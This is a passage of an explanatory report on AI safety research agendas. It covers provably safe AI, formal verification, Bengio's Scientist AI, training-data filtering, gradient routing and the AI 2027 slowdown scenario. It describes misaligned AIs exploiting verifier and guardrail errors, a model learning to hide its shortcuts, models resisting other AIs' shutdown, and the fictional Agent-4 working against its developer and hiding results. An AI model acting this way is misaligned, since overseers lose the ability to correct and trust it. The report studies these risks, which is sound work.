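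If a specification replaces harm with something easier to measure, such as the number of collisions, a car can satisfy it by staying in the garage. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: a measure that normally tracks what people care about often stops tracking it once somebody optimises for it. A more capable AI will find more ways to satisfy the measure without doing what people wanted, so it needs a more accurate specification.

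Developers could instead require that the AI never do anything it believes is harmful. This would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network, which interpretability can't yet provide. Or they could learn the specification from people's choices. But many different sets of preferences fit the same choices, and often even unlimited data would not show which set is right.

### Proof as the only path

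Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) went further in *Provably safe systems*, where they argued that proof is the only way to guarantee safe and controlled AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general abilities. Under their proposal, people would set precise limits on what may happen in physical, digital and social systems. An AI would have to supply a proof of safety with every action it recommended, even if nobody could understand the AI itself.

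The proofs would also have to cover the hardware, because attackers have already broken into verified software by exploiting physical properties of the machines it runs on. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore start with sensors, memory and processors that provably meet their specifications and reveal any tampering. They would then build larger systems from these parts and base each system's proof on the proofs for its parts.

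They would also replace some neural networks. Researchers would use interpretability tools to extract the algorithm a network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and prove things about the code. This is one way to achieve Alexander's best case for the last stage of Plan A, in which a more mathematical kind of AI replaces today's systems. But it needs far better interpretability tools than exist today, and the extracted algorithm might be enormous. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. A readable model of the world may likewise be easier to build than a readable version of the AI that acts in it, which is a reason to keep the two separate.

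The 2024 paper, which Tegmark and Omohundro both co-wrote, is more modest. It recommends a portfolio in which developers use cheap tests now and invest in proofs for later. It also lists applications that need no definition of harm: computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted place or after a set date. Such chips would help governments enforce a slowdown even if nobody proved an AI safe.

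### How Safeguarded AI changed course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, started the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, directed by Dalrymple. The programme was meant to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build support for a rule that powerful AI may act only through a "gatekeeper", which would check the AI's outputs much as the verifier checks the car's actions. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, £18 million was to go to a non-profit that would develop the necessary machine learning.

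ARIA cancelled that part in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than expected, so ordinary models would soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to fund. The money went instead to an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple favoured a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

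Nora Ammann has since taken over the programme. Ammann's revised plan from May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a second reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will focus first on cybersecurity and is due to end in 2027.

A programme that began as a way to provide safety guarantees for powerful AI now mostly uses AI to prove that other things are secure. This is useful because a misaligned AI can do less damage if it can't break into a power grid. But the original problem remains unsolved, and work on it stopped partly for political reasons. Under a deal like Plan A, governments could require gatekeepers, so the programme's original approach would make sense again.

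### What a proof costs now

For decades, formal verification took too much skilled labour for most software. The usual example is seL4, a kernel (the core program of an operating system). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. The proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Ammann notes, however, that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

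Writing proofs suits language models unusually well. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, observed that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates nonsense, because a small, trusted program called a proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model tries again. At first the models still needed close guidance. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how Anthropic's coding agent completed many complex proof steps on its own while an expert acted as its project manager. By the autumn of 2026, agents were finishing very large projects with much less help:

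| Project | What the proof establishes | Limits | Size and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | The kernel's code does what its specification requires | Assumes that the hardware works correctly | 200,000 lines, 20 person-years |
| 123 software libraries (2026) | 239 test programs finish without a crash, memory error or failed assertion | Inputs under 64 MB, one thread, a modelled RISC-V chip and Linux system | About 180 million lines |
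| Fermat's Last Theorem (2026) | No positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is above 2 | Only the three standard axioms of the proof checker Lean | 13 million lines, 11 days |
| Classification of finite simple groups (2026) | Every finite simple group is on the known list | Only the known theorem, with every step checked in Lean | 43.1 million lines, 24 days |

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work on software libraries that the company did with its partner Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tries to crash open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of inputs. Such tests implicitly specify that the software shouldn't crash. A program turned them into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input below the size limit could cause a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic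 Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) is the source for the size limits. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

Not crashing is a much weaker property than the one proved for seL4, because a program can give wrong answers without crashing. In one case, Claude proved something closer to seL4's property when it showed that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard. The choice of RISC-V is another limit, since most personal computers and servers use x86 chips. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof that covers the whole run of a Linux program on an x86 chip.

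The mathematical projects turned existing proofs into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes agents that followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded once they shared a map of all the theorems and their dependencies, with only occasional instructions from one researcher. Mathematicians who began a similar project in 2024 had expected it to take years.

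Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, and the proof that the list of them is complete fills about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the company Axiom Math, reports 34 places where the company's computer-checked proof had to depart significantly from the published record. In one case, a published argument for an important theorem had a flaw, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, uses a different argument to avoid it. The computer-checked version is therefore more reliable than the original, which specialists had relied on for decades.

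These results show that AI has made the verifier's work much easier, but the other two parts, the specification and the world model, were easy in every case. Fermat's Last Theorem has a one-line specification and needs no world model. The specifications for the libraries came from existing tests, and the world to be modeled is a computer, which people designed to behave predictably.

### Why neural networks are hard to verify

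The gatekeeper in the car example works without examining the inside of the network. Developers might also want to prove something about the network itself, such as that it never produces a dangerous output, but this is much harder than proving things about ordinary code.

Many neural networks consist of neurons that compute max(0, x). Such a neuron is off and outputs 0 when x is negative, and is on and outputs x when x is positive. If we fix which neurons are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly check whether it can produce a dangerous output. But k neurons can have up to 2ᵏ on/off combinations to check. For 300 neurons, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Large language models have millions of neurons, and most of them compute more complicated functions.

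Clever methods rule out many combinations at once, but they probably can't do so for every network. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying networks of this kind is NP-complete, which puts it in the same class as a famous logic problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. To turn this condition into a neuron, write 1 for true and 0 for false, and compute

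max(0, b − a − c)

The neuron outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. A network with one such neuron for each condition can add up their outputs to count the failed conditions, and a few extra neurons can restrict the inputs to 0 and 1. Proving that this network never outputs 0 would prove that the puzzle has no solution. A fast way to verify every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast, and nobody has found a way to do that.

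Until October 2026, many computer scientists also assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the hypothesis that the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. If this were true, the time needed to verify the hardest networks would grow exponentially with their size. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof.

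The refutation removes a reason to think that exponential time is unavoidable, but it doesn't make verification fast. Whether P equals NP is still open, so there may be no algorithm that solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, the usual standard for practicality. An algorithm can take less than exponential time and still be too slow to use. If one needed 2^√N steps for N variables (an invented rate), a puzzle with a billion variables would take about 2^31,600 steps. Translating a question about a network into 3-SAT also requires variables for all of the network's arithmetic, so N is far larger than the number of neurons. For a large network, the new method might therefore be no faster than trying every combination of neurons.

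The practical ways around the problem don't depend on the hypothesis. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and developers could train networks to be easy to verify. The team behind Ammann's programme is also interested in neural certificates. Suppose a neural network controls a power grid. Researchers train a second network to measure how far the grid is from stable operation, then prove that every action of the controller lowers this measure by at least some minimum amount, which means the grid must become stable. Finding a suitable measure is hard, but AI can search for one, and checking it takes much less computation.

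Before computing time matters for a language model, researchers need a mathematical statement to prove. Nobody can yet write "this network has no hidden goal" as one, so a faster verifier would not yet help.

### Proofs about models of the world

The most common criticism of this agenda is that a proof covers a model of the world, not the world itself. People who verify software for a living make the same point. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technique but isn't reassured to hear that a system has been verified, because verified systems still have bugs.

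*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that provably safe AI was feasible and warned that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. The objection about physics is the weaker one. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the best current theories are accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require an AI to stay within those conditions. They concede that physics alone would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from the laws of physics.

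They also reply, more generally, that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world. In a world model, those beliefs are written out, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is an advantage over testing, which often relies on an unstated assumption that the tests resemble real use. But an assumption that is open to inspection can still be false, and inspectors may miss an error in a model with millions of lines.

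Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can overpower humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires predicting the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. However, an AI seeking power needs only one working plan, which it can adjust along the way, whereas a proof of safety has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's accurate model may also exist only as unreadable numbers inside a network. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and readable, and they note that such a model would itself amount to an AGI.

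Modellers can avoid predicting people by allowing for everything they might do, as the car's world model does for the driver in front, but this makes the AI more cautious. If the model allows for any pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment, no car can drive past a pavement at normal speed. An AI that advised a government would have to allow for every possible reaction of millions of people, and could prove almost none of its recommendations safe.

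Errors in the model are also more dangerous when the AI is capable. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ requires that ε hold for the situations the AI actually brings about. Engineers can estimate ε for a car from past driving, because whether a road is wet doesn't depend on the car. But a misaligned AI looking for harmful actions that the verifier will approve will seek out the situations the model gets wrong, so an ε estimated from ordinary use would be far too low. The errors have to be so rare or so harmless that even a superintelligence can't exploit them.

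### The parts that still take years

The verifier is no longer the slow part for software and mathematics. It also doesn't need a trusted AI, because the proof checker would reject a false proof whether the AI was scheming or had made a mistake. Much of the proving could therefore start on the first day of a slowdown instead of waiting for Plan A's last stage.

Specifications and world models have no such checker. Ammann writes that when proof becomes automatic, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which humans have to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help by criticising a proposed specification or finding cases where two candidates give different answers, and people would then decide which answer is right. For limited properties, such as keeping a safe distance, this might take days or weeks. Harm in general first needs a workable definition, which takes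 conceptual work of the kind done in agent foundations. AI may speed up that work a great deal or hardly at all. Dalrymple and colleagues also want society to decide collectively how much risk is acceptable, and AI systems that think a hundred times faster won't make that public debate a hundred times faster.

For an AI that deals with people and institutions, the world model is probably the hardest part to speed up. Experts can divide up the work of reading it, and Bengio's Scientist AI is one proposal for learning such models, including their uncertainty, from data. But experts also have to compare the model's predictions with what happens. If serious errors occur at random, a model has to run for about 30 years without one before its users can be 95% confident that it makes fewer than one per decade. A thousand test cars can collect 30 years of driving in 11 days, but there is only one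 world economy, and data from its past don't show how it will behave once AI systems do most of the work.

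## New training methods built for alignment

Researchers use interpretability tools and gatekeepers on networks that have already learned their goals, whatever those goals are. Some researchers would prefer to change the training so that the network learns better goals or none at all. Weight-sparse training already changes the method to make a network readable, but not what the network is trained to do.

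### How developers train frontier models today

Developers train a frontier model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a large fraction of everything people have ever digitised. In reinforcement learning, the model tries things, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), divides the second stage into three kinds of training:

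- Reasoning: the model writes out its thinking before it answers and earns reward when the answer is right.
- Agentic training: the model uses software tools or deals with people, and earns reward for completing the task.
- Alignment training: the model earns reward for behaviour that human raters approve of, or that another AI predicts they would approve of.

Bengio blames both pretraining and reinforcement learning for misalignment. People with goals wrote the text used in pretraining, so a model that imitates them can pick up their goals, including self-preservation. Reinforcement learning rewards results regardless of how the model gets them. Flattery often pleases a rater more than the truth does, and in Google's training accident a model learned to keep quiet about its shortcuts. Staying in operation and gaining control also help with almost any task, so a model trained on enough tasks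 may learn to seek both.

If the harm comes mainly from pretraining, a company can't solve the problem by improving only the last stage of training. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in April 2026, Rob Wiblin suspected reinforcement learning, but Bengio pointed to experiments in which models disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from being shut down. It is hard to see what reward this would earn, but many people would do the same for their own kind.

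### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio's alternative is the Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true without preferring any outcome. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed it, and LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, is now developing it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps.

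The first step is to relabel the training data. If somebody claims on a web page that the Earth is flat, the data records that they made this claim there, which is true whatever shape the Earth is. Only direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs go in as plain facts.

The second step is to train a network, the Predictor, to estimate the probability Q(y | x) that a statement y is true given other statements x. The target is the Bayesian posterior:

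Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

Here D is the relabelled data, and P is higher for explanations that are short and fit the data. When the Predictor explains someone's claim that the Earth is flat, training forces it to assign a probability to the Earth being flat. It also evaluates other explanations, such as a group of people sharing a false belief. Since the explanation must also fit the rest of the data, the probability of a flat Earth stays low however many people assert it. For harder questions, a second component proposes intermediate statements and the Predictor rates each one, which gives users a chain of reasoning they can check.

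The training signal depends only on how well the Predictor explains a fixed set of data, not on what happens after somebody uses its answers. Developers are also not allowed to choose between two versions of the network by how well their forecasts turned out after release. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance. Earlier proposals for question-answering AIs lacked it because they assumed developers would reward the AI for accurate forecasts. Such an AI could raise its score by making the world easier to predict, in Bengio's extreme example by getting everybody killed.

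The third step is a guardrail, which is ordinary code around the Predictor. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. Suppose the harm has a one-in-a-million chance of happening without the answer, and the threshold is a doubling of that chance. The guardrail would withhold an answer that raised the chance to three in a million, but release one that raised it to 1.5 in a million. However, 20 released answers that each multiplied the chance by 1.5 would together raise it to about one in 300. The theory therefore depends on a further assumption, that the answers released by a perfectly honest Predictor would be safe when taken together.

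People describe the harm in ordinary language, so nobody has to write the mathematical definition that Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, found so difficult. If a description has several readings, the Predictor accounts for all of them, and one dangerous reading may be enough for the guardrail to block an answer.

### What the safety theorem assumes

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of the harm above a set limit. They prove that

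P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

The definition of R sorts all possible Predictors into groups with similar training scores. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when the networks' weights are random, as they are before training. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, but nobody can calculate C or R for a real network.

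According to the paper, R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In its example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, which could severely harm 100 healthy users only if the Predictor misjudged 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

The authors offer this only as an illustration, because a scheming network's errors would not be independent. A single hidden goal could cause all 10,000 errors. They think training won't produce such a goal because nothing in the training signal rewards it. Belrose's argument about gradient descent was similar, and its weakness was that developers can reward concealment by mistake. Consequence invariance rules out the most obvious ways of making that mistake, but a bug in the training code could reintroduce one of them.

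The design also has no algorithm yet for the relabelling, and the network might have beliefs that it can't express in words. The theorem doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes. Researchers could test the claim that R is small by looking for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't establish it.

The greatest gap is in experimental evidence. The theory paper leaves testing to future work. In an experiment listed on LawZero's research page, researchers added noise to the activations of existing language models for one sentence, and the models, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters, could tell which sentence it was. This suggests that models might be able to notice when they are being trained, but it is little evidence of whether a Scientist AI would be honest. Bengio said in April that LawZero would train models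 of under 10 billion parameters from scratch. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then and expected hundreds of millions from governments.

### When somebody turns the predictor into an agent

Anyone with a good Predictor can list possible actions, ask how likely each one is to achieve a goal, and carry out the best one. Critics therefore object that a safe non-agentic system will not stay non-agentic for long. When Wiblin raised this, Bengio agreed that turning a Predictor into an agent is about that simple. Bengio now plans to build an agent this way, and regretted emphasizing so heavily in earlier talks that the system was not an agent, because companies want agents.

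In the short term, Bengio would use the Predictor to check the actions of existing agents. A company that asks one of its ordinary models to monitor another can't be sure the monitor is honest. A Predictor would be an independent judge, and it could need less computing power than the agent because it only has to forecast harm. Later, the same network would both propose actions and estimate their harm.

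An agent searching for a good plan will also find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand. An agent that tries 10,000 harmful plans is almost certain to get at least one approved. Bengio proposes that the network also estimate how reliable its own judgements are, so that the guardrail can reject doubtful cases. If this caught 99% of the mistakes, the chance of at least one harmful plan getting through would fall to about 10%. Developers could lower it further by training the two functions together and not pushing the agent to optimise in areas where the guardrail is unreliable. Bengio concedes that no guardrail would withstand a fully adversarial agent.

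This reply explains how a careful developer might build a safe agent, but a careless one could still build an unsafe agent from the same Predictor. Bengio accepts that somebody could remove the guardrail, and thinks this makes international agreements necessary. The July theorem doesn't cover agents either. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes them as current research. The published safety argument therefore doesn't yet cover the systems that companies want to sell.

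### Choosing what a network learns and where

A less drastic approach keeps today's training methods but uses a classifier to remove documents on a dangerous subject from the pretraining data. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues did this for knowledge related to biological weapons, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the removed material. Their other abilities didn't suffer, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computation. However, the models could still use the removed information if somebody put it in the prompt, so filtering protects less when an AI can search the web.

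Removing dangerous facts limits the harm a model can do but doesn't align it. In January 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues came closer to aligning one by pretraining models of the same size on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding documents in which AIs behave well cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misbehaving AIs raised it. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. However, a scheming model would also give good answers when tested, and documents about well-behaved AIs might help it work out which answers the testers want.

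Filtering also depends on a classifier that finds nearly all the relevant documents. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced gradient routing, which is meant to work even when the classifier misses some. Ordinarily, each document can change weights anywhere in the network. During training, corrections pass backwards through the network along its connections. Gradient routing multiplies the correction from document i along connection e by a chosen number α(i, e), where 1 lets the correction through and 0 blocks it. If developers block corrections from virology documents everywhere except in one group of neurons, the network learns virology mostly in that group, and they can delete it after training. The group also tends to respond to virology documents that nobody labelled, so much of what the network learns from those documents is stored there too.

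The 2024 experiments used models with up to 700 million parameters. In one, a small agent learned to move around a grid. Routing put its wanted and unwanted behaviour in separate modules even though researchers checked only some of its attempts. In December 2025, Igor Shilov and colleagues used a related method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did when a standard method had removed it from a finished model.

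In principle, developers could also route a tendency to deceive into a block and delete that block. But they would first need labelled examples, and they have none of scheming that nobody has detected.

### Human social drives as a reward function

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, bases his approach to alignment on human kindness. In his account of the brain, the cortex and several other regions learn nearly everything from experience, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply rewards according to rules fixed by evolution. An AI built along these lines would learn a model of the world and make plans, and its developers would write the reward function. Byrnes argues that most of the obvious reward functions would produce a ruthless agent. For example, an AI rewarded when a person presses a button would try to take control of the button.

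Byrnes wants to work out which reward function makes most people care about one another. In articles from late 2025, Byrnes described two possible parts of this function. Sympathy reward makes it pleasant to think a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that friend is in pain. Approval reward makes it pleasant to believe that people we admire approve of us, or to imagine that they would, so we take pride in behaving well even when nobody is watching.

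The main difficulty is that a fixed circuit has to recognise thoughts about other people, which every brain learns to represent in its own way. Byrnes suggests that innate detectors for faces and voices train a small predictor, which then responds to just the thought of a person. Imagining somebody's pain also briefly activates some of the same circuits as feeling one's own. A reward rule that combines these two signals could produce sympathy.

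Such an AI might be safer because its reward would depend on what it thinks about people, not only on what raters see, so it would gain less reward by deceiving them. But people with these drives still lie and start wars, and they can avoid feeling sympathy by not thinking about their victims. Nobody knows how the drives would work in a mind far more powerful than everybody around it. Nobody has trained a capable AI with such a reward function either, so there are no results to compare with the 6.9-billion-parameter experiments.

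The neuroscience behind this approach could easily take years, and a slowdown might not provide that time. Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a brain-like method that needs far less computing power than language models do, so inspectors who look for large data centres could miss its development.

### Why a change of method takes years

A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. O'Brien's models each took about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train, by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 900 times as many. A leading company has enough chips to close that gap quickly, but a frontier model can take months to train, and developers then have to test how it behaves. Getting a new method to work for three frontier generations in a row would take two years if each generation needed four months of training and four of testing.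 The generations would have to come one after another, because developers use the faults they find in one to decide what to change in the next. They would also have to adapt many of the tests and interpretability tools they had built for the old kind of model.

The new models must also be about as capable as the old ones. The Scientist AI would be trained without reinforcement learning, which is how today's models learned to reason at length and work as agents. Bengio thinks it could learn these skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next, and that its more structured reasoning might make it more capable. No one has tested this on a large model. The theorem also requires training from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing model would be much cheaper and might make it more honest, but the guarantee would not apply.

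Competition could rule out a training method that produces even modestly weaker models, because a company using it would lose customers and do slower research. Wiblin reports that critics think Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, given how fast frontier models improve and how much it costs to match them. Bengio answers that the network architecture and most of the training techniques would stay the same, so the work would not take a decade. A cruder version without the full guarantees could serve as a guardrail first and give researchers more time.

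A slowdown like Plan A would remove most of this competitive pressure. All legal developers would work under the same limit, so a company could use a safer but weaker method without falling behind. The company would still have to train and test each generation of models. Under an early halt, developers could test the method only up to the cap on training runs.

A shortfall in capability would still matter during a slowdown, because it would make cheating more attractive. Suppose, for illustration, that the safe method needed ten times as much computation for the same result. The AI Futures Project allows for a secret project with a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. If that project used the old method, it would be only three times worse off than a safe project with all of that power.

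### Training methods that changed in months

Developers have sometimes changed their methods much faster than this. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. By the end of February 2025, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had released their own.

This shows that the industry can adopt a new method within months, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Developers built reasoning models by keeping pretraining and expanding the stage after it. The models were more capable, so competition sped up their adoption, and developers could easily measure the improvement on problems with known answers. A new alignment method may have none of these advantages.

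*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Larsen, Alexander and two others, describes an equally fast change made for safety. In its slowdown ending, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, finds signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against the company. In October 2027, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and replaces it within about a month.

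| Date | Model | Speed-up of AI research | Can its overseers follow its thinking? | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 70× | No | Misaligned |
| October 2027 | Safer-1 | 20× | Yes, in English | Misaligned |
| January 2028 | Safer-2 | Above 20× | Yes, in English | Aligned |
| February 2028 | Safer-3 | 200× | Only Safer-2 can | The safety case looks good |
| April 2028 | Safer-4 | Superintelligent | Humans can't keep up | Researchers disagree |

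The switch to Safer-1 is fast partly because it returns to an older method, in which models reason in English as they did in 2025. Safer-1 is still misaligned because its training environment is largely the same, but people can now catch it plotting. The researchers also get lucky when they uncover the results Agent-4 had hidden after mostly solving mechanistic interpretability.

The new training method comes with Safer-2, about two months later. AIs do most of the intellectual work and all the coding at twenty times the normal speed, so those two months are equivalent to more than three years. According to the scenario, hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work alone. The scenario therefore assumes that AI can do a large job very quickly, although two real models recently failed Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method as good as a human one.

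OpenBrain also loses its lead by making the switch. A rival with Agent-4 would do as much research in one month as OpenBrain could do with Safer-1 in three and a half. By December, OpenBrain's Chinese competitor, which had been two months behind, has caught up. OpenBrain recovers only because the American government shuts down five other companies' AI projects and sells OpenBrain most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

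AI 2027 describes this ending as making optimistic assumptions about alignment and does not recommend it as a plan. Even with these assumptions, OpenBrain runs short of time. When Safer-4 arrives in April 2028, AIs have written most of the tests and safety arguments that people use to judge it. Some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain carries on because its Chinese competitor is close behind.

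## Human intelligence enhancement and brain emulation

In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, humans can no longer keep up with the AI they have to judge. Some researchers think humanity should first produce people who can keep up. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI want governments to halt AI development, use the halt to enhance human intelligence, and leave aligning superintelligence to the enhanced humans.

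### Why smarter researchers might succeed

Yudkowsky argues that a misaligned superintelligence would not let its makers correct it, so they have to get the alignment method right before they build it. People are bad at this because they tend to believe in a plan until it visibly fails. Yudkowsky hopes that much smarter researchers would recognise a bad alignment plan before anyone tried it, even if an AI had written the plan to look good.

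Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who now promotes human genetic enhancement, agrees with Soares that understanding minds takes a series of insights. Both think that extra workers can't speed up the series and that each insight usually needs an exceptional thinker. Benson-Tilsen also argues that funders neglect slow projects. If most funders expect very capable AI within ten years, and each funds only its top few projects, they will all choose projects that would help within ten years. A project that would take thirty years to help gets no money, even if the same funders see a fair chance that AI will take that long.

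Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, points out that enhancement could make the later years of a pause more valuable than the earlier ones, because each new cohort of enhanced people would speed up research again as it grew up. Dai gives another reason for the same pattern, which is that humanity may have to solve several problems to get a good future, not just one. Suppose that researchers have a 50% chance of solving any given problem without a pause, and that each decade of pause halves the remaining chance of failure. If the problems are independent, the chance of solving all of them is:

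| Length of pause | One problem | Four problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

The second decade adds half as much as the first if there is one problem, and slightly more than the first if there are four. Enhanced researchers would further raise the figures for later decades, since few of them would be working before the third.

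Anyone who makes this argument has to explain why a few thousand enhanced humans would succeed if millions of trustworthy AIs with top human ability would fail. The best answer is that developers may not be able to tell whether their AIs are trustworthy, whereas enhanced people would have human values by default.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is a form of intelligence enhancement that parents can already buy. In IVF, doctors often create several embryos but transfer only one or two at a time. A company reads each embryo's DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, and the parents can choose the embryo with the highest score. Thousands of variants affect intelligence, and researchers estimate their effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people.

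The expected gain in IQ points over an average embryo of the same parents is

gain = 15 × r × i(n) / √2

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and r is the correlation between score and intelligence, ideally measured by comparing siblings. The number of embryos is n, and the best of n random draws from a bell curve is, on average, i(n) standard deviations above the mean. The formula divides by √2 because siblings have only half as much genetic variance among them as the whole population, as *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains.

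Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up, presented a new predictor in September 2026 that explains about 19% of the variation in intelligence. That makes r about 0.436, so with ten embryos the gain is

15 × 0.436 × 1.54 / 1.414 = 7.1 points

| Embryos | i(n) | Gain if the predictor explains 19% | Gain if it explained 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 | 10.3 |
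| 100 | 2.51 | 11.6 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 15.0 | 21.7 |

Nucleus estimates that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos raises expected IQ by 7.2 points, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. Its other figure, 14.3 points, is the expected difference between the highest-scoring embryo and the lowest. Parents who didn't select would get an average embryo, not the worst one, so the smaller figure is the benefit of selection.

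*Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that a rival company, Herasight, entered the market with a predictor that it said was worth 6 to 9 points, and accused Nucleus of making misleading predictions. Herasight has since tested its score on 4,642 pairs of siblings and found a correlation of 0.355 with their results on a 13-question test. Such a short test is a noisy measure of intelligence, so Herasight corrected for the noise. The test's reliability was 0.607, and dividing by the square root of that raised the correlation to 0.456. With ten embryos, the correction raises the estimated gain from 5.8 points to 7.4. The correction is standard, and the larger figure is the relevant one for parents who care about ability rather than results on a 13-question test. But Herasight kept secret how it calculates the score, so outsiders can't check these correlations.

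All of these gains are predictions, because no child selected for intelligence is old enough to have taken an adult IQ test. In September 2026, an American advertising watchdog concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had advised in December 2025 that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use.

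Even if the watchdog's conclusion is right, embryo selection could still raise children's IQs on average. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, parents using a predictor as accurate as Nucleus's would pick the smarter of two embryos about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random.

Some embryos also never lead to a birth. If only five of a couple's ten embryos could, the gain falls to 5.4 points, the same as for five embryos. Predictors have improved a great deal since 2016, when a realistic allowance for such losses left an expected gain of less than one point.

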